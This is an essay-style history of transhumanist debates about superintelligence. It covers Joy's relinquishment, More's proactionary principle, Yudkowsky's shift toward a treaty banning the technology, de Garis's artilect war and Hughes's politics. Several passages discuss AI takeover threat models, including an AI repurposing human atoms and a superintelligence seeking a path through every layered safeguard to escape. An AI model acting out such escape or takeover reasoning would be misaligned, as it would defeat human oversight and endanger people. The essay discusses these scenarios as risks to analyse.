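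Bostrom agreed about the order but not about suppression. He wanted superintelligence early because people would have to face its dangers at some point, and it could help with other dangers. For example, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except that it would make uploading much easier, which might matter to someone who thought uploads were the safer route.

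He therefore recommended "differential technological development", meaning slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought that a completely effective ban on a profitable technology was probably impossible, but that a temporary restriction might be worth enforcing. If a country refused to regulate nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, he thought other countries should first try persuasion and, if that failed, be ready to use force, including a pre-emptive strike on a country that had attacked nobody.

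Worley also wanted to move quickly, although he thought the chance of disaster was then high. He believed that the research that brought the singularity closer would also make it safer, and that delay would mean millions of deaths. This argument holds only if researchers learn to make AI safe at least as fast as they learn to make it powerful. His fallback plan, which was worse, was to try out code automatically, perhaps with a genetic algorithm, until a Friendly AI turned up. He thought this should be possible by 2040 at the latest. If the fourth premise is true, the first sufficiently capable unfriendly AI would end the search.

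### Joy and the case for giving up the research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. He was then disturbed by a passage in Kurzweil's book about how people might come to depend on machines without deciding to hand over power. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was so complex that turning the machines off would be suicide. Joy discovered on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

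Joy was most afraid of self-replication, because an engineered virus, a nanotechnological machine or a robot could copy itself, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but small groups might be able to build the new technologies with knowledge alone. He expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030. After a career of trying to make software reliable, he doubted that building such robots would go as well as supporters imagined.

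Joy considered other ways to escape the danger and rejected them. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

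Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up unilaterally because they were very hard to create but, once created, easy for others to copy. An international convention followed in 1972, and one on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police, and that inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale. He suggested giving companies new protection for their intellectual property in exchange for openness. He also suggested asking scientists to take an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath and to report violations.

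More replied that May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible countries held back, they would be disarming themselves. He accepted limited restraint, such as designing nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, but he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves.

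The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy supposed, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. But More's answer works better for nanotechnology than for AI. A country that understands an engineered disease can develop a vaccine against it. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a responsible country gains no defence by building one first. More agreed that runaway AI was a serious concern and called for "preventative measures against rogue AIs", but did not say what they would be. He also remarked that AI seemed to recede with every step towards it, so he may not have thought the question urgent.

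### The cost of not acting

More's second argument, which he made again in 2026, was moral. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because it is familiar, and thought it would be unforgivable to hold back the research that could end it. He would not necessarily have favoured relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate".

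A rough calculation shows when this argument holds. Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 550 million in ten years, which is 9% of the six billion people alive in 2000. If superintelligence would save all of them, and only people already alive count, then delaying it by ten years is worthwhile if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about nine percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction. But More thought that a ban would not lower the risk and would probably raise it, in which case every year of delay is a loss.

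More later turned this way of thinking into a general rule in *The Proactionary Principle*, which drew largely on a summit the Extropy Institute had held in 2004. The participants had criticised the precautionary principle, which holds that people should take measures against a possible harm even before science has established the cause, and that whoever proposes an activity must show it is safe. More objected that the principle considers only the worst that a new technology might do and ignores the harm done by going without it. He argued that it would have ruled out electricity and chlorinated water.

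In version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he promised nine component principles and listed ten. These are the ones that bear most on extinction:

- Anyone who wants to restrict a technology has the burden of proof.
- Decision-makers must count the opportunities lost by giving it up.
- Known threats to health and the environment come before hypothetical ones.
- Restrictions deserve consideration only if the possible harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and they should be in proportion to it.

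More also wrote that people learn by acting as well as by anticipating. This is good advice for pesticides, where people can correct a mistake, but poor advice for anything that might kill everyone, as Bostrom's point about trial and error had implied three years earlier. The rule about known threats has a similar problem, because extinction remains hypothetical until it happens. To take an invented example, a disease certain to kill a million people would take precedence over a 1% chance of losing all six billion, although the second threat's expected toll is 60 million.

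Someone who feared superintelligence could still find support in the document. More gave irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, and allowed people to discount a harm only as far as they could adapt to it, and nobody can adapt to extinction. The two sides would then disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which may decide the matter when neither can prove much.

The sociologist Steve Fuller argued the proactionary side against Bostrom. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. He also thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. That seems right for climate change, his example, but a machine whose goal required the planet's matter would have no obvious reason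 to stop after killing only some people.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Around 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity "as fast as possible". By 2025 he had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He had always expected superintelligence to be able to do what it liked with humanity, but he had changed his mind about what its goals would be.

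In the *Principles* he preferred a superintelligence to a superweapon because people could rely on it "not being blindly destructive". By April 2001 he was no longer sure that intelligence alone would produce kindness, and was working on Friendly AI as a way to design kindness in. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now considers Friendly AI a failed project. He calls large language models "black boxes" because nobody can inspect them well enough to know how or why they do what they do. He had once hoped that programmers would choose an AI's goals carefully, but he does not think anyone can do that with a system they don't understand.

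This also undermines his old case against bans. When he compared a ban to letting Hitler have the bomb, he assumed that whoever built the technology first would gain something from it. If everyone dies whoever builds it, a rival who ignored the ban would gain nothing, and a government that understood this would want a ban out of self-interest. The danger then comes from governments and companies that don't believe it. Yudkowsky now proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. This amounts to relinquishing the technology he had most wanted to hurry, and it is very close to what Bostrom recommended for nanotechnology in 2002.

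It may also be easier to enforce than Joy's version. Bostrom had thought bans were least practical for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large plants, and data centres are large plants. But a treaty could lose this advantage if researchers found ways to build superintelligence with much less hardware.

### The debate of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated these questions online with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had chaired the 2004 summit. All four had been influential on the Extropians list. A self-described member of the "hardline pro-AI camp" reported the debate for Mindplex, and he credits several of the arguments only to "other participants".

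Yudkowsky argued that an AI doesn't have to hate people to kill them, since it may have another use for their atoms. His example was the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom later made famous. He and Sandberg each noted that they might have invented it. The idea of using people's atoms goes back at least to the "spare atoms" of the *Principles*, although Yudkowsky had then allowed that the superintelligences might be right.

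More repeated his argument from 2000 almost unchanged. He argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) could help to prevent this, so failing to use it is also a risk. Others called that failure an existential risk in its own right. It would meet Bostrom's definition only if a desirable future has to include the people now living, and Bostrom had left that question open.

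The newer disagreement was over black boxes. Some participants answered that language models are only tools for building their successor, which might be a "white box" that reasons openly, like a scientist. Yudkowsky's objection would not apply to such a system. But people would have to check a design that a black box had produced, and nobody has yet shown that they could do this for a mind more capable than their own.

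His opponents also defended a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail only once in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, but not for a superintelligence trying to escape, which would look for a path through all three. The participants also proposed a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI risks. This resembles the shield that Drexler had proposed and Joy had rejected.

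When asked what would count as success, Yudkowsky said his treaty would have succeeded if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war. Enhancement came up again as the safer path if nobody could align a powerful AI, much as den Otter had argued in 1999. Yudkowsky was still sceptical of enhancement, although he had come to agree with den Otter about powerful AI.

Some of the discussion was about whether people should expect AIs to share their values at all. One proposal was that humans and AIs should make concessions to each other and live together through trade, much as More had argued against den Otter. Vita-More pointed out that the participants were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as evidence that some misalignment is harmless and even useful. That is often true among humans, but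 Yudkowsky's argument is about a mind that could overpower the others, which none of the four participants could have done.

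## Mixed positions: merging with machines, or building AI first and enhancing humans afterwards

A mixed position combines two of the four outcomes in the same future. Den Otter feared extinction and wanted enhancement, but his position was not mixed, because he expected only one of them to happen. In some mixed positions, the two outcomes happen to different people, as when some upload and others stay behind on Old Earth. A future in which both happen to the same people is harder to classify. In a merger, humans and machines gradually become one population, which an observer could describe as enhancement or as replacement. In the plan that many singularitarians preferred, people build a superintelligent AI first, and it then helps everyone become superintelligent too.

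### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil began his 1999 book by predicting that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth by the end of the twenty-first century. He then qualified the prediction, writing that its truth "depends on how we define human", according to *Ray Kurzweil, The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Man, 2010), a hostile set of reading notes. If people had merged with machines by then, the most capable beings might still be human. Computer Graphics World (2000) reported that by 2099 he expected "no longer any clear distinction between humans and computers", and that most beings that seemed conscious would have no permanent body.

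The jacket of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) calls merging "the essence of the Singularity". Kurzweil expected most people to add implants, so that the nonbiological part of their thinking would grow over many years, rather than have their brains scanned and copied in one operation. On the book's website, he dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In the first chapter, as reproduced by The Kurzweil Library, he predicted that the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. He kept to this view in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

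However, a definition of "human" does not determine what happens to anyone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil predicted that people would meet nonbiological entities that claimed, very convincingly, to be human and to have feelings. Some of these entities would never have been people. If "human" includes them, a world in which every biological person had died and only such machines remained would still count as human.

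Suppose that in 2099 ten billion minds began as people and added machinery to themselves, ten trillion began as programs, and nobody can tell which is which by talking to them. The ten billion have gained what advocates of enhancement promised, but the other minds outnumber them a thousand to one. If those other minds make the important decisions, machines have taken over from humans. So merging with machines doesn't settle whether people will survive the merger themselves, or whether anyone who was once human will have a say afterwards.

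Kurzweil also gave a reason to doubt that merged humans and machines would remain one population. In *Scientific American*'s "Merging of Mind and Machine", he pointed out that a person who learns French cannot copy that knowledge into someone else's head, whereas machines can immediately share what any of them learns. He concluded that computers would "necessarily soar past" the human level once they reached it. The same reasoning suggests that a fully non-biological machine would outpace a person who still had biological neurons. She could give up her neurons to keep up, in which case the merger ends in uploading, or keep them and live beside faster minds that did not need her. Kurzweil expected those minds to reflect the values of the society they developed in, so he may not have considered this a danger, but his optimism then depends on the machines' motives as well as on the implants.

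### AI first, for the sake of enhancement

Yudkowsky's principle of Apotheosis describes a future that most transhumanists would have liked. He hoped for "growth in mind, in intelligence, in strength of personality" for every human being, without end, and contrasted it with a "sterile round of endless physical pleasures". He wrote that the principle covered both the transhumanist and the altruist reasons for being a singularitarian. He hoped even the most selfish transhumanists would think upgrading everyone to godhood sounded at least as much fun as being a god.

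The principle does not specify how people would get there. The case for AI first was about method, and it went roughly like this:

1. The aim is for everyone to be able to grow far beyond the human level.
2. The technologies for this, such as safe uploading, are very difficult, and humans working alone would develop them slowly and lose volunteers along the way.
3. A superintelligence could develop them much faster and more safely.
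4. The quickest way to enhance everyone is therefore to build a superintelligence that wants to help.

Many singularitarians wanted to build AI first and use it to enhance humans afterwards, much as someone with ten thousand sums to do might spend the first month building a calculator. They could therefore share the aims of other transhumanists while taking little interest in their projects.

Yudkowsky seems to have settled on building AI first before he gave much weight to enhancing humans afterwards. In September 1999 he called singularitarianism better than transhumanism. Den Otter tried to show him that this was irrational. Causing a singularity might be worth 10 emotional points to Yudkowsky, but if it killed him he would never get any more, while a person who uploaded and lived forever would collect infinitely many. Yudkowsky replied that if collecting points were the purpose of life,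 a superhuman AI would see this and collect infinitely many itself. If it were not, he was free to award 20 points to causing a singularity and 5 to living forever. He explained that he wanted to find the truth more than he wanted to stay alive or be happy.

Den Otter's calculation is correct for anyone who cares only about their own future satisfaction, but it cannot persuade someone who cares more about something else. Yudkowsky included Apotheosis in the *Singularitarian Principles*, so people who shared den Otter's goals could still agree with Yudkowsky about what to build.

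In the same exchange, Yudkowsky asked den Otter why he did not build a superintelligence whose innate desires were to make him, everyone who had helped and everyone else on the planet happy. This would avoid the difficulty of uploading and attract far more supporters. Yudkowsky also argued that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives while becoming a superintelligence, programmers could use the same pattern to build a reliably benevolent one. If he could not keep them, uploading would not protect what he cared about either.

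The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because an upload would copy human motives even though nobody understands them. Programmers who wanted to make an AI kind would have to know what kindness consists of, or find some other way to produce it. Human motives might therefore survive self-improvement even if nobody could write them into a machine. Yudkowsky had a better point when he asked what made human minds so much more stable and trustworthy than AIs, and wrote, "Do you have any idea what kind of muck is down there?"

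The AI-first plan also concentrates the risk in its first step. If a programme of brain implants partly fails, it may injure some people and make others a little more intelligent, whereas a failed AI may kill everyone. Even if the AI works as intended, it will have the power to stop people from enhancing themselves before they begin, so for a while they will depend on it completely. Someone who chose this plan had to believe that designing a benevolent superintelligence was easier than safely making humans superintelligent.

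### De Garis's three camps

De Garis sorted people by a single question, whether humanity should build "artilects", his abbreviation for artificial intellects of godlike power. De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, described only two factions, the Cosmists and the "Terras", whom he later renamed Terrans. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, added Cyborgs, people who put artilect components into their own brains, but could not decide whether they were a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists. De Garis's 2008 paper *The Artilect War* gives each of the three its own arguments:

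- Cosmists want to build artilects. They think a human life of 80 years is puny in a universe billions of years old, and they find in the project a religion that scientists can believe in.
- Terrans want to forbid artilects. Nobody can be certain how such a machine would treat humans, so the only way to avoid the risk is never to build one. They consider the Cosmists selfish for gambling with everyone else's lives.
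- Cyborgs, or cyborgists, want to become artilects by altering their own brains bit by bit. Some of them hope this will end the dispute, because everyone could do it.

The Cosmists also argue that curiosity, commercial profit and military rivalry make artilects unstoppable. A Terran could accept this prediction and despair. To explain why artilects would be good, de Garis told a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There would be no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. He asked what equivalent of the Ninth artilects might create that humans are too stupid to imagine.

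The story is a fair argument that stopping evolution can have a downside that those who stop it cannot see. But it is a poor argument for accepting extermination, because bacteria still exist in enormous numbers. Bacteria also had no plans or families, and they did not have to agree to what came next.

De Garis's scheme has no place for Friendly AI. He allowed that artilects might treat humans well, but thought nobody could be sure they would continue to. In 1990 he argued that an artilect would improve itself by random experiment, as evolution does, and that its "moral circuits" might change until it had no sympathy for humans. He also noted that every mind has some top-level structure that no higher structure judges, so an artilect that altered this structure would have no standard for telling whether the change was an improvement. He suggested that it might have to use survival as its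 standard instead, as evolution does.

The artilect might instead judge each proposed change by the goals it already had. A machine that cared about people would then have a good reason not to experiment on the circuits that made it care. Yudkowsky hoped for roughly this, but it helps only if the original goals are right and the machine can predict what its changes will do. De Garis avoided the problem by refusing to call an obedient machine an artilect, which leaves open whether a machine could be independent and still kind.

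### The grain of sugar

De Garis thought that a human who added an artilect's components would in effect become an artilect, and that Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they hated the machines. He wrote that a grain of sugar has more potential computing capacity than the human brain "by a factor of trillions". He imagined a young mother adding such a grain to her newborn baby's brain. The child would spend about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts and the other 99.9999999999% on "artilect thoughts (whatever they are)". De Garis wrote that the mother would in effect have killed her baby and would have an "artilect in human disguise".

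In 2008 de Garis explained where such figures come from. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of ten thousand trillion bits a second. He expected engineers to store one bit on every atom by about 2020 and to switch it in a thousandth of a trillionth of a second. He calculated that a handheld device could then process a trillion trillion times as many bits as a brain. He was wrong about the date, because memory chips were nowhere near one bit per atom in 2020. He also admitted that capacity does not produce intelligence until somebody learns from neuroscience how to organise it.

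Kurzweil could hardly dispute de Garis's proportions, because his own were more extreme. If the nonbiological part of a mind is a trillion trillion times more powerful than the biological part, biology's share is a trillion times smaller than the share de Garis left to the baby. But Kurzweil disagreed with de Garis about what this means. He saw a person as a pattern that can change gradually and remain the same person, so someone who adds to her mind in stages continues to exist, however little of it is still biological.

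The size of the human share alone does not seem to matter much. A trillionth of the baby's new capacity equals an ordinary brain's, so she could still think every human thought she would have had anyway. How the rest of her mind behaves matters more. If it serves her wishes, as a calculator serves an accountant, she is a human being with extraordinary resources. If it forms wishes of its own, they will probably decide how she acts, leaving the human part little influence. De Garis assumed the second case without arguing for it.

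The baby is also the hardest case for Kurzweil's claim of continuity, because she receives the whole trillionfold increase at once, before she has a character that could continue. A trillionfold increase is about forty doublings. A woman of thirty who doubled her mind's capacity every year would reach the same increase at seventy, and would have forty years to notice changes she disliked and perhaps reverse them. Kurzweil's claim is much more plausible for her, though even she might approve of every yearly change and end up wanting nothing she had wanted at thirty.

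De Garis had a stronger objection to the hope that Cyborgs could prevent the conflict. He called it naive because it required all of humanity to change at the same rate, which he was sure would not happen. If capacity doubles every year, a person who starts enhancing herself ten years after her neighbour will always have about a thousandth of the neighbour's capacity. Kurzweil's single population would contain many such gaps, and those who never started would fall further behind each year. But if people started at many different times, there might be no clear line between two sides, which would make it harder to organise a war.

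### The predicted war

De Garis expected the quarrel to begin in people's homes. Families would buy household robots, replace them every few years with better ones, and notice that the gap between the robots' intelligence and their own was shrinking. Political parties would form, and then someone would start assassinating the heads of robot companies and burning down their factories.

De Garis wrote that Terrans would have a reason to strike early, because they could not win a war against finished artilects but might defeat the humans who wanted to build them. They would seize control of the world government, which he thought likely to exist by the middle of the century, and try to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. Cyborgs would hasten the attack, because a Terran could not tell from a distance who was still human. But the Cosmists would have read the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves.

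He estimated the deaths by extending a graph of the tolls of earlier wars. He put the Napoleonic wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and his extended curve reached billions, which he called "gigadeath", for a war late in the twenty-first century.

Three wars are very little evidence for such a curve. At most, they could help estimate how many people a major war might kill, but not whether one will occur. The argument about striking early is more serious, but it assumes that Terrans would know when their last chance had come. It also assumes that killing the Cosmists would prevent artilects from being built, although de Garis himself thought the economic and military pressure to build them would be enormous.

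### The missing teams

Finney described the scheme to the Extropians list in August 1997, when it still had two camps, and found their names confusing. He remarked that de Garis, whose artificial brain was to have a million neurons, had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

On 13 September 1999, den Otter (1999) told the list in *Artilects & stuff* that people could now join a Cosmists Team or a Terrans Team online. He agreed with the prediction of war and supposed he must be a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Spike Jones, another list member, asked which team would suit someone who believed that artilects were "dangerous as all hell" but that nobody could stop them indefinitely, so responsible and ethical people had to develop them carefully.

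Yudkowsky answered the next morning, "Probably the Grown-Ups Team," which he described as the team for people who think AIs are even more dangerous than Jones had said, but that humans are more dangerous still. He added that de Garis seemed to expect the two sides to settle the matter in a planetary debating match. This was unfair, since den Otter's message had quoted de Garis's prediction of a war that would kill billions.

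Den Otter also told Jones that responsible people would probably try to control an AI with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought this would probably fail, so he would join "the *uploading* team". Within about a day of the first message, he had given up the Terran position and come up with one close to that of the third camp, which de Garis's scheme did not yet include.

Jones's question had no answer within the scheme because each team combined a belief about the danger with a decision about what to do. Jones had described a person who agreed with the Terrans that artilects were dangerous, expected the Terrans to fail, and therefore wanted to build artilects carefully. A Terran soldier would treat this person as a Cosmist, though the person might not want to create gods. In his reply, Yudkowsky added the question of how dangerous the world would be without AI. Someone who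 feared a nanotechnological war might build an artilect to keep humanity alive, the same reason a Terran would have for forbidding one.

The added category of Cyborgs fits den Otter but not Jones. It does not fit Yudkowsky well either, since he wanted to build the machine, like a Cosmist, and hoped that it would give everyone what the Cyborgs wanted. In November 1999 he counted human-level AIs, people with brain surgery and human-computer hybrids all as "us", because they would think in much the same way, and expected them to share one fate when far greater minds arrived. This grouped modest cyborgs with humans, but would have put de Garis's baby among the far greater minds. When a television documentary about the artilect war was due in June 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) was still dismissive, writing "Cosmists versus Terrans? What planet did these guys grow up on?" He was equally contemptuous of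 Joy's proposal of relinquishment.

De Garis could reply that the decision has two sides, since people will either build artilects or not. If a government voted on a ban, Jones's careful builder and a worshipper of artilects would be on the same side. But the vote would not measure how bitterly people disagree. De Garis used to ask the audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. They could answer only yes or no, so would-be Cyborgs had no option of their own. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the audiences split roughly evenly, which convinced him that the war would be especially bitter. Some of those who said yes may have been prepared to wait twenty years for better safeguards, and some of those who said no might have said yes if those safeguards existed.

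In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay for Kurzweil's website, de Garis (2001) asked himself whether he was a Cosmist or a Terran and answered, "I'm both." He thought never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species, but he also wanted to warn people while they could still stop him. In his book he called himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. This is ambivalence rather than a mixed position, because he did not expect both sides to get what they wanted. He kept building artificial brains, arguing that they would be useful and fairly safe for another thirty or forty years.

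## Political quarrels over the labels, and surveys of who accepted them

De Garis expected new political parties to form over whether to build artilects. In the early 2000s transhumanists mostly argued over the older question of how much governments should do, but their views about the future affected their answers. Someone who expects a superintelligence to end poverty within twenty years has little reason to argue about taxes, but people who think enhancements will arrive gradually and be expensive at first have to consider who will pay for them.

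James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because it seemed to make politics unnecessary. He sat on the executive committee of the World Transhumanist Association, so he was also taking a side in a dispute over what the movement should become.

### Four kinds of transhumanist politics

Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, sorted transhumanists by their politics rather than by what they expected to happen. He called the extropians libertarian transhumanists, a term he took from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and wrote that they saw the state and any form of egalitarianism as threats to their self-transformation. *Extropy* had listed libertarian politics as one of its topics in its first issue. In 1991 it published an essay by Morrow on the economist David Friedman's idea that private firms could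 produce law, and one by More on how order can arise without anyone directing it.

By 2002 More had dropped Spontaneous Order from his principles. He denied that extropianism was libertarian and said it could suit several kinds of liberal society. Hughes replied that most extropians had not changed. In a poll of the Extropians list that February and March, 56% of respondents called themselves "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15% chose other positions, most of which favoured a minimal state. More's recommended reading on economics also still leaned libertarian. This is decent evidence of the list members' politics, but it does not show that people had to be libertarians to accept the principles.

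Hughes contrasted the extropians with his own organisation, which he described as liberal and democratic. Its Transhumanist Declaration, first published in 1999, mentions the possible extinction of intelligent life, calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", and advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, but supports no party. An early version of the Association's FAQ suggested that a society troubled by unequal access to enhancement could tax the rich and offer free services, including genetic enhancements paid for by social security. Its discussion of how posthumans would treat humans recommended building stable democratic traditions and extending the rule of law to relations between countries.

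If institutions built now will help to protect unenhanced people living alongside posthumans, transhumanists have political work to do before any posthumans exist. This argument makes most sense for enhanced humans, who would have grown up under those institutions. An AI built in a laboratory would not have, so its designers would have to give it some other reason to respect the law.

Fascist transhumanism, the third kind, had very few adherents but forced other transhumanists to decide who could use the name. In 2000 Hughes revealed that one site in a "webring" of linked transhumanist websites was full of neo-Nazi propaganda. The site's owner, who called himself Marcus Eugenicus, wanted a state that would use coercion to breed a superior species. Members of the ring argued over whether a neo-Nazi could be a transhumanist and whether to expel him. The ring's owner refused to remove the site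 and closed the ring instead. In February 2002 the World Transhumanist Association resolved that organisations preaching racial supremacy "are not transhumanist".

An association can vote on whom to admit, but the resolution also makes a claim about what the word means. Eugenicus wanted something beyond present humans, so he would pass a test with only that requirement. He would fail Bostrom's test, which requires the technologies to be widely available, and the Extropy Institute's, which rules out forcing enhancement on people.

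Hughes favoured what he called democratic transhumanism, in which governments would make the new technologies safe and effective and share them fairly. He admitted that it had no organisation yet. He traced its ancestry to socialists such as Edward Bellamy and H. G. Wells, and argued that the left had lost its enthusiasm for remaking humanity after Nazi eugenics and the atomic bomb. His case was partly tactical, since he thought an elitist movement would never attract a mass following. He may have been right, but this has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do, and a democrat and a libertarian could both expect machines to replace humanity, or both expect everyone to upload.

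### The exchange of January 2002

On 6 January 2002 Hughes sent the Extropians list a link to a draft of the essay and asked for comments. Yudkowsky replied within two hours, addressing only the passages about the singularity. Hughes had written that most extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic". Millennialism is the belief that a sudden event will soon end the present order and replace it with a far better one, often for a chosen few.

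According to the draft, this belief explained why extropians usually dismissed the dangers of new technologies as easy to fix or acceptable given the rewards. Yudkowsky pointed to an archived debate about defences against grey goo, in which he could claim "the most worried outlook". His example does not show what most extropians thought, though den Otter had been at least as worried about AI. The charge that extropians accepted the risks is harder to reject, since Yudkowsky had wanted to build an AI even if it had only a 50% chance of being benevolent. But he took the danger seriously, and wanted to go ahead because he thought waiting was even more dangerous.

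Yudkowsky next objected to Hughes's definition of the singularity as an abrupt rupture brought about by "some confluence of genetic, cybernetic and nano technologies". He said that outsiders often used this definition but transhumanists rarely did. The Singularity Institute used the term for the events that follow from greater-than-human intelligence in any form, so nanotechnology mattered only if it helped to produce that intelligence. Yudkowsky rightly corrected Hughes's statement that Vinge's idea referred specifically to AI, since Vinge's paper also covers networks, interfaces and biology. The definition matters to the main charge because a vague "rupture" is easy to compare to the Second Coming, whereas a claim about intelligence can be disputed on technical grounds.

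Hughes cited a 1997 paper by John Bozeman for the claim that the idea of the singularity had its roots in a "transcultural millenarian impulse". Yudkowsky answered that Bozeman gave no evidence and only mentioned the singularity in passing, alongside other ideas he considered millenarian. Yudkowsky thought critics had to show that supporters' specific technical arguments were insufficient before attributing the belief to religious fervour. He pointed out that people told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers, and that these stories did not stop the aeroplane from flying.

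This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that the singularity is false because people want it to be true. It is a weaker answer to a claim about why the idea is popular, since people can believe something true for bad reasons. But a critic who makes that claim needs evidence about the believers, such as signs that they accept weak arguments for a sudden change more readily than strong arguments for a slow one, and Hughes had none in the draft.

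Hughes had also called the singularity "literally a deus ex machina" and said it attracted libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no particular collective action. Yudkowsky asked, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" By his definition, someone who merely waited for the singularity was not a singularitarian. Hughes seems to have meant political action, such as winning elections or persuading governments. The Institute needed programmers and donors, but not political action of this kind.

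In the harshest sentence of his draft, Hughes predicted that the singularity would "elevate the techno-savvy elite while most likely wiping out everybody else". Yudkowsky said that the *Singularitarian Principles*, *Creating Friendly AI* and the discussions on SL4 all contradicted this. Hughes had also written that an extropian's best insurance was to work individually at staying ahead. Yudkowsky could think of only two people who had liked much about that view, one of them den Otter. He said that singularity communities soon marginalised anyone who claimed to have no interest in group action.

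His documents show that singularitarians intended to save others as well as themselves, but not that the singularity would spare everyone else, because a project can fail whatever its founders intended. Yudkowsky himself thought an AI might go badly wrong, so he and Hughes disagreed less about the danger than their statements suggested.

Finally, Yudkowsky complained that Hughes had attacked the wrong people. He wrote that those interested in the singularity were a separate group within transhumanism, which included progressives such as Goertzel and the writer Damien Broderick. He called the essay's division of everyone into supporters and opponents of liberalism "appallingly parochial".

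### What Hughes changed

Hughes answered some of these objections in the version of March 2002. He now wrote that, among millenarian movements, belief in the singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument", and that its popularity "also" came from the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. He conceded a good deal here, although he still counted the belief as a millenarian movement. He also broadened the charge by attributing these expectations to "most transhumanists" instead of most extropians, as in the draft. He kept his description of Vinge, the deus ex machina and the sentence about the elite.

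He also quoted Moravec as saying that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". The remark is callous, but it is poor evidence for a belief that an elite will escape, because Moravec was talking about humans in general.

Hughes also added results from the poll of the Extropians list. On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough or upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. The question is too broad to show how many believed in the singularity. A medical advance was one of the popular answers, and someone who expected a cure for ageing in 2017 could still think Vinge's superhuman minds impossible.

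### The quarrel a decade later

By 2012 Hughes treated singularitarians as a group distinct from the extropians, as Yudkowsky had asked. He divided them into types, from optimists like Kurzweil to those who, like de Garis, expected a catastrophe. He called the Singularity Institute messianic and thought its plan to protect humanity from dangerous AIs by building a friendly one was magical thinking. He still thought the belief suited libertarians, because there is not much point in politics if governments are too slow and stupid to affect the outcome and a few programmers can decide it.

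Hughes also accused libertarians and singularitarians of campaigning in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association, which had become Humanity+, and of pushing out the left. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) describes a four-day vote by members that January among candidates who had posted statements. The libertarians and singularitarians may well have campaigned as a bloc, but Hughes was not a neutral witness. He had been the Association's executive director, and the losing side in an election could be expected to call it a takeover.

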